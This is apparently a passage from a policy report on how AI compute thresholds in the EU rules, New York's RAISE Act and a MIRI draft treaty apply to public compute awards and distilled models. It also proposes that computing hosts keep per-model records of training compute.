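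The Commission's 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models uses a narrower count, which for models without systemic risk includes only compute that directly updates the parameters. The student's total would therefore be 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, even with private data. This is below the threshold, but a model that can competently perform a wide range of tasks may still qualify as general-purpose. This exception seems especially likely to apply to distilled models, because they can do more than would be expected from their own training compute.

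The exclusion of public data matters for programs that fund many related projects. For example, the EuroHPC project that generates instruction data for Iberian languages has an award worth 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. If the team publishes the data, every later project can train on it without adding any of that compute to its own total. The compute recorded for a model can therefore fall when an earlier project publishes its data. However, requiring each user to count that compute again would discourage data sharing that benefits research.

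As first passed by the legislature in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) treated a distilled model as a frontier model if its teacher was one and its own final training run cost more than $5 million. The act based this cost on average market prices for cloud computing, so free public computing time would have counted. At an illustrative $2 per GPU-hour, a UK award of 1.4 million GPU-hours would be worth $2.8 million and the MareNostrum ceiling about $9.3 million.

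Even so, the clause would have had little effect on public projects. The duties applied to "large developers", meaning those that had spent a total of more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. A research group could have produced a frontier model by distillation without having to comply.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The new text has no distillation clause, so when a student model is trained from scratch on a frontier model's output, only the student's own compute now appears to count. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amended act also defines large developers by revenue instead of compute spending.

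MIRI's draft would probably require approval for the student model's training run, because the run would exceed 10^22 FLOP. Generating the data would be inference on an existing model, which the draft generally allows. A project could therefore use far more compute to prepare a training run than the draft allows for the run itself, unless the authorities refused to approve training on such data.

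### The case for exempting public awards

A government might want to exempt publicly awarded compute from frontier rules because the awards are small and the hosts already supervise them. EuroHPC and the UK publish ceilings for their main AI calls. EuroHPC and INCITE name projects and list their computing time, and reviewers read each project's plan before it starts. Every host logs who used which GPUs and for how long. A regulator can learn much more about a project on Isambard-AI than about a company that rents the same number of GPUs privately.

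New York has already moved partly in this direction. The State Senate's final text exempts academic research at the state's colleges and universities, as well as Empire AI, a state-backed consortium that provides computing to research institutions. Neither exemption depends on the amount of compute. The text doesn't mention companies that might use Empire AI's machines.

With a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, an exemption for small awards would do very little for the projects it is meant to help. A model trained from scratch within one small award is already below the threshold, so its developer has no frontier duties. The exemption would matter only when a team had combined awards or started from a large existing model, which is when the size of an award is the least reliable guide to the model's total compute.

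Awards of a fixed size will also support more capable models over time. At the threefold yearly trend, the largest UK award, 2 × 10^24 FLOP, would in about a year and a half match what 10^25 FLOP achieves now, and in about three and a half years match what 10^26 achieves now. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. A second improvement of that size would immediately raise what the largest UK award can achieve above what 10^25 FLOP achieves today.

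Some public awards are also large. NAIRR and ABCI state no general maximum, and both EuroLingua-GPT and AuroraGPT received awards that nominally exceed 10^25 FLOP. A blanket exemption for public compute would cover those awards. A size limit on exempt awards would exclude them, but a team could still combine several smaller awards.

The argument for an exemption is stronger where thresholds are low. MIRI's approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP could apply to hundreds of small academic projects, most of which do nothing the treaty is meant to stop. But the supervision that makes these projects low-risk is also a reason to give their hosts a formal role. A host could approve and monitor small runs on a regulator's behalf, and under the existing laws its records could serve as evidence that a model's total compute is below the threshold. This would spare researchers most of the paperwork without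 creating an exemption that larger projects could use.

### Records that would give a total per model

Hosts track compute use by project, but the thresholds apply to models. To total a model's compute across several awards, a developer can use the European Commission's hardware method, applying the formula separately to each period with a constant number of GPUs and adding the results.

It is hard to tell which periods belong to the same model. For example, a British team might extend an open model using two public awards and some rented computing.

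| Compute | FLOP | In the EU total? | Who has the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the original model | 7.0 × 10^24 | Yes | Its developer |
| Further pretraining on Isambard-AI | 1.6 × 10^24 | Yes | University of Bristol |
| Evaluations and exploratory runs on Isambard-AI | 0.4 × 10^24 | No | University of Bristol |
| Writing private synthetic data on LUMI | 0.2 × 10^24 | Yes | LUMI |
| Post-training on rented GPUs | 1.4 × 10^24 | Yes | A cloud company |
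| Total that counts | 1.02 × 10^25 | | |

The team's new training uses 43% as much compute as the original training, so the team is the provider of a model above the EU threshold. Bristol's award would equal only 20% of the threshold and LUMI's 2%, so neither host would have any reason to check the model's total compute.

To add up the total, a host would need several things that its scheduler does not record:

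- which model each job trained, under an identifier that stays the same across awards and machines
- the checkpoint or released model that the run started from, and an estimate of the compute behind it
- the measured training speed, or the numbers of active parameters and tokens
- whether the job updated the model, generated data for it or only tested it
- where any synthetic data came from, and whether it is public
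- other public or private computing used for the same model

Teams already have most of this information because they need it to run the training. A provider whose model exceeds the EU threshold also has to send the European Commission the model's total compute to two significant figures and explain how it calculated the figure. Hosts could ask for the same details in the report that EuroHPC already requires at the end of an allocation. A short code calculated from each checkpoint file, called a digital fingerprint, would let two hosts confirm that one run continued another without either seeing the model.

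A host could also check the figures a team reports against its own logs. If a team used 1 million Hopper GPU-hours but reported only an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens, the implied utilisation would be about 1.3%. The host could then ask whether the team had spent most of those hours on experiments or had left out a model. It could not run this check on GPUs the team had rented elsewhere.
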